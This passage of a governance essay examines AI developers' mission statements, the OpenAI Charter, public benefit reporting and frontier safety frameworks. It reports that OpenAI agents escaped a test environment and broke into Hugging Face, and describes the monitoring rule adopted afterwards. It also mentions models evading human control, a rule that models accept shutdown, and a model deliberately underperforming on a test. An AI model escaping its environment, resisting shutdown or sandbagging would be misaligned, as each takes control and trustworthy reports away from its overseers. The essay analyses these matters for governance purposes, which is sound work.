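| 2016–2017 | OpenAI aims to advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, help the world build safe AI, spread the benefits widely and evenly, and share its plans openly |
| 2018–2019 | OpenAI drops the sentence about openness and working within a larger community |
| 2020 | OpenAI drops "as a whole" after "humanity" |
| 2021 | The mission becomes to build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity, and OpenAI now aims to develop and deploy safe AI itself |
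| 2022–2023 | OpenAI adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | OpenAI replaces the whole text with one sentence: its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |

That makes six wordings of the mission statement and five changes. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, counts six changes and reports that "safely" was in every earlier filing. Every earlier filing mentioned safe AI, but only those for 2022 and 2023 used the word "safely".

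The 2024 edit also removed the aim of distributing AI's benefits widely and evenly, and the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return," which had been there since 2016. That phrase was the only part of any version that ranked the mission against money, so by the test above, losing it matters more than losing "safely." But the edit also replaced "build" with "ensure," so the text again states a result instead of a means.

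Altman signed OpenAI's 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* on November 17, 2025, three weeks after the restructuring agreements. Further down, in its account of the year's work, the return still uses the old phrase when it refers to the importance of building AI that "safely benefits humanity."

### The dispute over "safely"

Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, drew attention to the deletion in a February 2026 article for The Conversation. Ebrahim reads it as a sign that OpenAI now ranks profit above the safety of its products, and argues that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critique published a year after the restructuring, connects the deletion with OpenAI's closure of four safety teams over about two years.

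Gioino quotes OpenAI as saying that the words changed "to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity," and that it planned to reach this goal mainly by trying to build safe AGI and share the benefits. In May 2025, OpenAI had also written that its mission "remains the same." TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI’s growth raises questions about charitable compliance* reports that a spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, had earlier told the Associated Press much the same thing.

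OpenAI is right that the short sentence was not new. It appears in the 2018 Charter, and Not For Private Gain quoted it from the nonprofit's articles of incorporation seven months before Altman signed the return. Those articles carry more legal weight than a tax form. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) preserves the mission "as currently codified" in them and requires OpenAI Group to adopt the same mission. The deletion is therefore poor evidence that the restructuring itself lowered the priority of safety. Closing safety teams is better evidence because it changed what the company could do.

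Ebrahim's argument about accountability is stronger. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI, but it does so in a press release, which does not change the certificate of incorporation. Without the word "safely," a critic has to show that a dangerous product fails to benefit humanity, and OpenAI can answer by pointing to all the people it helped. However, no filing defined "safely," and the mission-only rule probably does more for safety than that word did, because it controls what directors may consider. The agreements do not replace the deleted phrase about financial return except on safety and security matters.

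OpenAI Group now needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, and the Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting. The memorandum does not require this notice for a change to the Charter.

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" nears AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and assist it instead. That promise makes little sense for a company whose mission is to build AGI. OpenAI's stated reason is that a late race could leave too little time for safety precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

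No board could carry this out as written, because it would first have to decide what counts as AGI. The Charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" does not specify whether to count tasks, jobs or wages, or whether to include physical work. A forecaster who leaves out physical work could expect AGI years earlier than one who includes it.

Somebody also has to estimate a rival's chance of success within two years. Suppose three advisers put it at 35%, 50% and 70%. The mean is about 52%, which is better than even, but the median is 50%, which is not. The board needs to choose how to combine the estimates before it sees them, because afterwards each director will know which method keeps OpenAI in business.

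The rival must also be ahead of OpenAI. If the board gave the rival a 60% chance and OpenAI 65%, the rival would pass the suggested threshold without triggering the promise. Developers tend to be optimistic about their own progress. *Not For Private Gain* cites an interview in which Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system that he would call AGI by the end of 2026. A board that accepts such forecasts will rarely conclude that a rival is about to build AGI first.

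The board needs to define "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" by standards that a competitor could meet, such as a record of outside testing and of delaying releases when tests went badly. Otherwise directors can always find a reason to say that the competitor falls short. They also have to consider the Charter's commitment to avoid undue concentration of power, since helping the leading project could leave one company in control of AGI.

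Stopping competition might mean that OpenAI stops training new frontier models but keeps selling ChatGPT, or that it leaves the market. OpenAI could offer the rival staff, computing capacity, research or money, but the rival would have to accept the help. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors not to compete, so lawyers would need to design the arrangement early. If they began only after the trigger, the work might take up much of the two years.

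The board must also decide whether keeping the Charter's promise is a "safety and security" issue, because the mission-only rule applies only to such issues. If the rule applies, the board cannot consider the stockholders' losses, which would be enormous. The promise appears under the heading "Long-term safety," which is a good argument for applying the rule.

OpenAI has made none of these definitions public. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called OpenAI Group's adoption of the Charter a key concession. But Not For Private Gain notes that the Charter's promise to step aside for another project would have to be in OpenAI Group's certificate to bind the company legally, and it is not there. In April 2026, Altman published five new principles, which The Decoder says also serve to justify some of the company's business decisions. The website index.vn reports that they leave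 out stepping aside for another project. In June, OpenAI (2026) said these five principles guide its work. The Charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in September. The board should state in writing that the Charter prevails where it conflicts with the five principles, since the Charter is what the attorneys general bargained for.

### Reporting outcomes to the public

Section 366 of Delaware's corporation law requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The statement must include the objectives the board set, the standards it adopted to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of whether the company succeeded. These requirements are close to the test for a required outcome. But the board chooses its own standards,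 and unless the certificate or bylaws provide otherwise, no outsider has to check the results.

The company also does not have to publish the statement. *Not For Private Gain* points out that Delaware law does not require PBCs to report annually to the public, although Ebrahim writes that they must. For Anthropic, the difference between reporting to stockholders and reporting to the public is now small, because anyone can buy a share and receive what stockholders receive.

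OpenAI accepted a stricter duty in its agreement with the California Attorney General, which requires OpenAI Group to publish "fully public reports at least annually that demonstrate its progress toward its mission." The agreement doesn't specify measures, an auditor or a calendar date. Management could also demonstrate progress without mentioning setbacks.

The natural deadline for the first report was late October 2026, a year after the restructuring. OpenAI does not appear to have published it by early December, so nobody outside the company can assess what it measures. OpenAI might argue that "annually" gives it until the end of the calendar year, which is a possible reading but a strange one for a company that wants to show the public its progress. Senior managers of OpenAI Group must also be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee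 must be available to do so twice a year. The public learns nothing from those meetings.

Not For Private Gain has asked for eight topics in the report:

- what counts as a safety and security decision
- how the Safety and Security Committee has used its powers
- what resources the committee has
- how it learned of safety incidents
- how directors with two jobs manage their conflicting duties
- what OpenAI has done to prepare for the stop-and-assist promise
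- whether the Foundation's control would survive a public offering
- how the board decides that a director is independent

These are sensible requests, but they mostly concern how OpenAI governs itself. A report could answer all eight without showing whether anyone's life had improved.

Figures for spending and wealth have the same weakness because they describe resources rather than outcomes. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the Foundation pledged $1 billion in grants over a year, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays a New York Times report on its wealth. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that people concentrate on the money, but that whether the product serves humanity as its developers envisioned matters just as much. He cautioned that tax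 forms are not well suited to showing that.

### Writing one required outcome

A hypothetical developer is a public benefit corporation whose mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. Its board wants at least one result it can check, so it chooses medical care for young children in poor countries.

A first draft reads, "Rural clinics have access to our medical model." That is a means, since a clinic could have the model and never use it. The directors try again:

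> By December 31, 2029, sick children under five at 2,000 rural clinics in low-income countries receive correct treatment in at least 75% of visits. That rate is at least 20 percentage points higher than at similar clinics outside the program, and each additional child treated correctly costs no more than $125. This result takes priority over revenue, up to $50 million a year.

A strict reader of Carver would prefer to count the children who survive. The board might accept correct treatment as a substitute measure, because deaths are rarer and comparing them reliably would therefore require many more clinics, but it should record that choice. Independent doctors would review a random sample of visits, including those where the clinic turned the child away, so that nobody could improve the score by refusing difficult cases.

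Suppose each clinic sees 1,000 sick children a year, or 2 million in all, and the program spends the full $50 million in 2029. If the clinics reach 75% and the comparison clinics stay at 50%, the gain is 25 percentage points, or 500,000 more children. That works out to $100 per additional child, so management has met the requirement.

If the comparison clinics have also risen to 60% for unrelated reasons, the gain is only 15 points, or 300,000 children, at about $167 each. Management has failed, even though its clinics reached the same 75%. A report that gave only that number would make the result look like a success.

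The chief executive may choose how to achieve the outcome, such as by building a medical model, training nurses or paying for a competitor's better product. If the competitor's product benefits the children, management gets the credit.

One such outcome cannot represent benefit to all of humanity. The board would need to state several more and should keep the broad mission as an overriding requirement. Otherwise, management may neglect the benefits that nobody measures.

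The sentence about revenue has a precedent. The *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), written for an OpenAI affiliate, put the duty to the mission and the Charter ahead of any obligation to make a profit. But a priority without a ceiling is hard for management to follow, because taken literally it would require the chief executive to spend everything on the clinics. The $50 million ceiling makes the instruction usable. If computing capacity runs short, management serves the clinics before paying customers until the cost for the year reaches $50 million, and then it must ask the board.

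## Stating what managers may not do

A required outcome leaves the chief executive free to choose the method. The developer in the last example could serve its 2,000 clinics with a model that also helps people make nerve gas, unless its board had forbidden that.

For a limit to be usable, the board must state which act it forbids, what threshold triggers the ban, and what evidence management needs before it may go ahead. The board must also state what happens if that evidence is missing, who may grant an exception, and who must be told. Boards most often forget the rule for missing evidence. Without it, management can go ahead because nobody has proved that the model is dangerous, and the people who would have to look for that proof are usually the ones who want to launch.

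### A rule with a clear default

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule the company adopted afterwards for its automated monitoring.

| Part of the limit | OpenAI's alert rule |
|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Letting suspicious activity continue |
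| Threshold | A highest-priority alert, which signals a likely breach of a critical security boundary |
| Evidence needed to continue | A conclusive finding that the alert was false |
| Default | Staff pause the activity after 30 minutes |
| Exceptions | None stated |
| Who must be told | The safety, security and research teams |

If staff are still arguing after half an hour, they stop the run, and they don't have to show that anything dangerous is happening. OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with the new monitoring, and the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A replay of a known incident is an easy test, but it shows that a 30-minute default could have made a difference.

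The rule has two weaknesses. OpenAI writes that teams are "expected to pause," which is less strict than "must," and it doesn't list the board among the people to tell. Directors don't need to hear about every alert, but they should probably hear whenever staff let one go past the deadline.

Anthropic announced a less complete rule in November 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to do research on future models. The act and the waiting period are clear. But Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the rule exempts safety work, and much AI research can pass as safety work. Someone other than the researchers who want to use the model should decide which projects qualify for the exemption.

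### The safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards a model's dangerous abilities require. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which stronger safeguards or a halt become necessary. Safety frameworks are the closest thing AI developers have to Executive Limitations, though management drafts them and makes most of the decisions under them.

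OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each category has a High threshold for models that could make an existing route to severe harm much easier, and a Critical threshold for models that could open a new one. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes Astra, the first model the company placed at that level, as able to do this.

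OpenAI's management may not release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and management must halt further development until it has specified them. The Safety Advisory Group, a staff body, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. Fortune (2025) reports that before April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. The current version of the framework replaced that ban with the safeguard requirement. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework again.

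Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in effect since July 8. It lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and separately what the whole industry ought to do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

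Anthropic's plans for itself can differ greatly from its recommendations for the industry. If a model could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its present ones to more uses of the model, and to advise governments on detecting such threats. For the industry, it recommends showing that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with the model or its stolen weights, the numbers that make the model work. That would probably require security strong enough to stop most operations by the best state hackers.

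Anthropic has revised the policy four times since the rewrite:

- Version 3.1, in April, clarified the threshold for automated research and stated that Anthropic remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it.
- Version 3.2, also in April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and gave it approval over the reviewers.
- Version 3.3, in May, narrowed the biological and chemical threshold to match the threat more closely.
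- Version 3.4 changed the automated research threshold again. It also cut the guaranteed readership of fully unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

The revisions strengthened the trust's oversight but did not restore the commitment to stop. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the February version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments." This description is nearly right, though the policy does commit Anthropic to publish reports, submit some of them to outside review, and delay in certain circumstances.

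The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, automated AI research and models that might evade human control. When a model reaches one, Google DeepMind prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A corporate governance body must find this case adequate before general release. The September 2025 version extended the practice to large-scale internal deployment, Google's own use of a model, when the risk comes from automated research.

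### One limit in three versions

All three developers have a threshold for AI that does AI research, because it could bring every other danger closer.

| | OpenAI, Critical self-improvement | Anthropic, automated research | Google DeepMind, automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | Models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI | A model that can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost |
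| What management must do | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Carry out its own plans for security, monitoring and testing | Make an adequate safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, overseen by the Safety and Security Committee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy | A corporate governance body |
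| Who must be told | The public, through findings published with each frontier release | The board, the trust and the public, through risk reports every three to six months | Governments, if the company finds a serious risk to the public that it has not reduced |

OpenAI sets the harshest consequence for crossing its threshold, which a developer would reach late. Anthropic's threshold comes earlier, but crossing it does not stop development.

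Anthropic's threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without AI's help and the fastest sustained pace it ever achieved without that help. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold rather than 18-fold.

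Suppose the old record is ninefold progress a year, but without AI progress would by now have slowed to threefold. AI help keeps it at ninefold. That is double the expected pace, because two years of threefold progress make ninefold, but it only equals the record, so Anthropic has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic chose this result deliberately in version 3.4, because the threshold should detect the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady pace may stay steady.

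Anthropic reported in August 2026 that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In the example above, that would mean a gain of about 76-fold instead of 81-fold, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell the two apart. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

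On November 9 Anthropic published a report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider to have met the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The statements are compatible because the policy covers expected progress as well as observed progress. But some of the policy's strongest duties, including mandatory outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, apply only when a *model* crosses the threshold, so Anthropic could have met it as a company without triggering those duties. Its board should decide in writing whether they apply.

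### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies find, analyze and treat risks, and how they govern that process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies had stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, or identified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

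SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the method, published scores for individual companies in July 2025: 35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI, 22% for Meta, 20% for Google DeepMind and 18% for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Graders have to judge how fully a vague sentence meets each criterion, so the two-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means very little, but a gap of fifteen points is more likely to reflect a real difference.

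These scores rate only the companies' documents, and a company could write an excellent framework and ignore it, or behave more carefully than it promises. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also covers conduct. In summer 2025 the Institute gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, which puts them in the same order as the document scores do.

Both assessments predate Anthropic's rewrite. The new version would probably lose points on criteria like SaferAI's for dropping the commitment to pause, and gain some for outside review. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, gives no score. It welcomes the new reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

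### If a competitor goes ahead

OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

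Anthropic's version works differently. Its policy commits it to delay only in certain competitive situations.

| Situation when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the automated research threshold | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
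| A competitor is close, and its safeguards are weak or unknown | No commitment to delay |

The last row describes the most likely situation, and probably the most dangerous one. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* summarizes the policy as a refusal to stop once a competitor has released a comparable model. The gap is wider than that, because the competitor need not have released anything. However, Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the table does not cover.

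The two developers also handle missing evidence in opposite ways. OpenAI's requirements stay in place if it cannot confirm what a rival has done, while Anthropic has no duty to delay if it cannot confirm what its rivals are doing. The evidence will often be missing because competitors keep their unreleased models secret.

Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If a careful company stops and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research or influence policy. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI has made a related argument for common standards, which would keep developers that put safety first from falling behind. GovAI adds that being honest about constraints is better than leaving in place a promise the company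 would break.

A developer's argument that most of the danger would exist without it is persuasive where its restraint would change nothing. But every developer can make this argument at once. Suppose five companies each release a model with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each can truthfully say that most of the danger would exist without it, yet together they create a risk of about 4.9%. GovAI worries that other companies will treat Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and so made future coordination harder.

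Recent delays suggest that competition leaves some room for restraint. OpenAI paused a type of training on its latest models for two weeks in 2026 and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's share price is weak evidence of what investors would accept, and six weeks is much shorter than an open-ended halt. Amodei wants a law that would block training or deployment past certain thresholds unless safety improves to match. This is close to the limit Anthropic used to impose on itself, and it fits the company's argument that such limits work only if they bind everyone.

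A board that accepts a competitor clause can still control its use. Anthropic's policy normally lets the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report. If the risk that other developers already create plays "a major role" in the case for going ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. This is a valuable safeguard, but management writes the report and can influence how large that role appears. The directors would be safer requiring their own approval whenever a report cites competitors as a reason to proceed.

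### Safeguards to be defined later

OpenAI's framework requires a halt at Critical until the company specifies adequate safeguards, but the company did not specify them in advance. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, objects that OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities or stated how sure it must be that safeguards work. This became a practical problem in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out a Critical capability in Astra. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) could continue. OpenAI was still developing a framework to require this.

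An undefined safeguard is less dangerous when the default is to halt, because management can't proceed until someone defines it. But whoever defines it will be writing the standard for a finished or half-finished model that the company has paid for and wants to sell, which creates a temptation to make the standard lenient. A board can reduce that temptation by having people outside the product team draft the standard, and by approving it before seeing the model's test results.

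Anthropic used to list required safeguards for future models and now asks for "a strong argument" instead. It found fixed lists too rigid, because nobody yet knows which tests will detect a danger or which protections will work. It had already stopped using predefined tests in 2024 because it thought they could miss new risks or trigger warnings too early. Its best tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

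These are good reasons not to have directors choose tests, and Carver would agree, but they do not justify leaving out the standard that the tests must meet. A board could let management pick any test and still require that an outside expert find the result convincing, or that the chance of a missed danger stay below a stated figure. Requiring "a strong argument" sets no such minimum standard, and under Anthropic's policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally judge whether the argument is strong enough.

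Some of Anthropic's most precise language is in its goals, even though it does not treat them as hard commitments. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method of getting past its own biological and chemical weapons safeguards that did at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty program combined. The deadline was January 1, 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished in October, after comparing the method with bounties it ran from April to September. Limits on management would also benefit from such specific dates and comparisons.

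### Forbidden customers and forbidden behavior

Customers can cause harm with a model that works as intended. Anthropic's usage policy barred customers from using Claude for domestic surveillance or autonomous lethal activities, the Indian Express reports. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until the end of that week to relax the policy. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance of Americans threatened their liberties.

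Anthropic refused Hegseth's ultimatum. It released its rewritten safety policy the same day, so the release was easy to confuse with the dispute. The dispute concerned Anthropic's usage policy, whereas the safety policy covers only catastrophic risks. In late October, Business Today still referred to a Pentagon blacklist in a headline, but it also reported that the company had expanded its business with the rest of the government.

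The case is a good test of a limit because the pressure was severe and the deadline short. A ban on "surveillance" would be hard to apply, since an army may lawfully watch the gate of its own base, and the supplier may be unable to see what happens on a classified network. A board could instead limit management by forbidding the chief executive to sign or keep a contract that permits a customer to select and attack human targets without a person's approval. Directors can check a contract even when they can't see how the customer uses the system. They should also decide in advance whether the chief executive may waive the rule, because a few days is little time to settle that during a crisis.

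Microsoft has drafted a code of conduct for the models themselves. The draft, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, THE Journal reports. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Failing the task is a clear default, which many of the limits above lack. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a board cannot hold a model accountable. The matching limit on managers would forbid them to release a model that resisted shutdown in more than a stated share of tests.

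### Conflicts of interest

A director or executive with an outside investment may favor a deal that is bad for the company or its mission. OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy in March 2024, after the inquiry into Altman's dismissal. Two months later it agreed to license content from Reddit, in which Altman held shares. OpenAI disclosed the holding and said that its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it. Delaware law encourages this procedure by making a transaction harder to challenge in court when informed directors with no stake in it approve it.

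The procedure works less well when the conflict is permanent. Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's board at the time of its restructuring, also ran Sierra, a company that sells AI customer-service agents. Taylor could leave the room when the board discussed a contract with Sierra. But nearly every decision about the price or release of OpenAI's models could affect a company that builds on them or competes with them, and a chair who left the room for all of those would have little left to do. The board then has to either accept the conflict because it values the person's judgment, or require the person to sell the holding or give up one of the jobs.

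Anthropic's rule for the outside reviewers of its risk reports is more exact than most rules for directors. The reviewing organization, the individual reviewers and anyone above them in the organization may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and none of these people may have a family member, romantic partner or housemate who works there. The rule on income is looser. Anthropic writes that reviewers should not be teams whose revenue depends "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, which seems to allow a team that gets 90% of its revenue from them. A board adapting the rule for directors could set a limit, such as 10% of income or $100,000 in shares, and treat any holding that a director failed to report as a conflict.

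### Rewriting a weak limit

A hypothetical developer has this limit: "We will not release a model with dangerous biological capabilities unless appropriate safeguards are in place." An outsider could almost never show that the company had broken it, because management decides what counts as dangerous and what counts as appropriate. The board rewrites it:

> The chief executive may not give anyone outside the company, except testers, access to a model that has reached the biology threshold unless its safeguards have passed the safeguard test. An outside laboratory with no financial interest in the company runs both the threshold test and the safeguard test. A model reaches the threshold if science graduates using it score at least half as high as specialists on the laboratory's weapons-planning exam. It passes the safeguard test if, after 500 hours of trying, the laboratory has found no method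 that gets usable answers to more than 3 of 300 dangerous questions. A model without a completed threshold test counts as having reached the threshold, and an incomplete safeguard test counts as a failure. Only the full board may grant an exception, in writing and for no more than 30 days. The company publishes the laboratory's scores and hours by the day of release, and any exception within three days.

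Suppose specialists average 70 points on the exam, which sets the threshold at 35. Graduates using the new model average 41, so the model has reached the threshold. The laboratory then finds a method that gets usable answers to 11 of the 300 questions, which means the chief executive may not release the model. Engineers repair the weakness, and the laboratory spends another 500 hours testing the model. The laboratory's best method now works on 2 questions, so the release can go ahead.

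If the company instead launches on March 3 and the laboratory's report shows only 430 hours of testing, any reader can see that management broke the limit, unless the board publishes an exception by March 6. If no report appears, management has broken the duty to publish, and no one has to prove that the model is dangerous to establish that. The exam questions can stay secret because an outsider needs only the scores, the hours and the dates to check compliance.

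Management could still train a model to do badly on the exam, or the exam could go out of date. The board should therefore keep a broad prohibition that applies even when a model meets the numerical limits, such as a ban on releasing any model that makes mass killing materially easier. Carver likewise places the ban on fiscal jeopardy above the ratio of assets to debts. The board should also review the numerical limits every year, before it knows how the next model scores.

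Some breaches of precise limits will be trivial. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline because its teams wanted to improve them. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The longer interval may well have been sensible, and Anthropic could discuss it honestly because under the old rule it was clear exactly how late the tests were. If the rule had required only "timely" testing, nobody would have known whether Anthropic had broken it.

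## Choosing which document holds each rule

The board that rewrote its biology limit still has to decide which document to put it in. If the limit is in an internal manual, managers who want to launch a model can change "3 of 300" to "30 of 300" the week before the launch. Directors would need a stockholder vote to correct a badly designed exam if the limit were in the certificate of incorporation.

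### From statutes to manuals

The usual documents, from hardest to easiest to change, are these:

| Document | Who can amend it | Who can see it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | Everyone | Whoever the statute names, such as an attorney general |
| Certificate of incorporation | The board and then the stockholders, plus anyone whose consent it requires | Everyone, because the state keeps it on file | Stockholders, in court |
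| Agreement with a regulator | Both sides together | Everyone, if the regulator publishes it | The regulator |
| Bylaws and trust agreements | Stockholders and usually the board, for bylaws; whoever the terms name, for a trust | Everyone, if a listed company files them; otherwise often only insiders | Stockholders or trustees |
| Board resolutions and committee charters | The board, by majority vote | Directors, though listed companies publish some charters | The board |
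| Published policies | Management or the board | Everyone | The board, and a regulator if the law requires the company to follow them |
| Internal procedures | Management | Staff | Management |

This order is only a rule of thumb, because a company can make a document harder to change than usual. Most boards can rewrite their governance guidelines at any meeting, but OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to amend its own.

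A board should put each rule in a document that the people it restrains cannot amend alone. A limit on the chief executive belongs in a board resolution or something harder to change. The mission-only rule restrains directors, so it is in OpenAI Group's certificate. If a founder holds most of the votes, even the certificate offers little protection, because the founder can choose the directors who propose an amendment and then carry the stockholder vote. Preventing that requires a statute or an agreement that cannot be changed without an outsider's consent.

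Publication is a separate decision. A board can publish a resolution and still amend it next month, but outsiders will then notice the change.

### The restructuring agreements

OpenAI's restructuring agreements turned many of its internal rules into promises to two state governments. The California memorandum is between the state's attorney general and OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. Most of the promises concern OpenAI Group, which is not a party, so the Foundation has to secure OpenAI Group's compliance through the certificate, contracts and its power to appoint directors.

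Not For Private Gain counts 20 commitments. All of them are in the California memorandum, and 18 are also in Delaware's statement of no objection. The other two concern OpenAI's headquarters and charitable assets in California. The table groups the 20 by where the main rule is.

| Main location of the rule | Commitments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Group's certificate (4) | The Foundation appoints the directors; OpenAI Group has the same mission as the Foundation; the mission-only rule applies; six acts need the Foundation's approval |
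| Contracts between the Foundation and OpenAI Group (2) | The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has an approval right over safety matters; OpenAI Group gives the Foundation staff, technology and other support free of charge |
| Board and committee arrangements (5) | The SSC can require safeguards or halt a release; its chair stays off OpenAI Group's board but may observe it; a second Foundation director also stays off that board; most of OpenAI Group's directors are independent; OpenAI keeps governance guidelines, conflict policies and three committees made up of independent directors |
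| General charity law (2) | Foundation directors owe their duties to the mission and the public; the Foundation uses its assets for its charitable purpose |
| The agreements alone (7) | OpenAI keeps its headquarters in California, publishes the OpenAI Charter, works to reduce risks to teenagers and others, reports publicly every year, meets the attorneys general's staff, gives 21 days' notice of certain changes, and trains directors who sit on both boards |

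The seven commitments in the last row depend most on the attorneys general, because no other known document requires them. Some are easy to check, such as the location of the headquarters. The promise about teenagers is so loose that almost any new safety feature would satisfy it.

The wording about OpenAI's Charter is weaker than many descriptions of it suggest. The California memorandum requires OpenAI Group to "publish" the Charter, which the memorandum describes as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. The Delaware Department of Justice puts more emphasis on using those principles. Neither gives a procedure for amending them.

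### Six approvals and 21 days

OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's prior written approval for six kinds of action. The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to certain changes. The actions that require approval and the changes that require notice overlap only in part.

| Act that needs the Foundation's approval | Does the 21 days' notice apply? |
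|---|---|
| Amending the Corporate Governance Guidelines | No |
| Amending Article III of the certificate, on the public benefit | Yes, if the mission changes |
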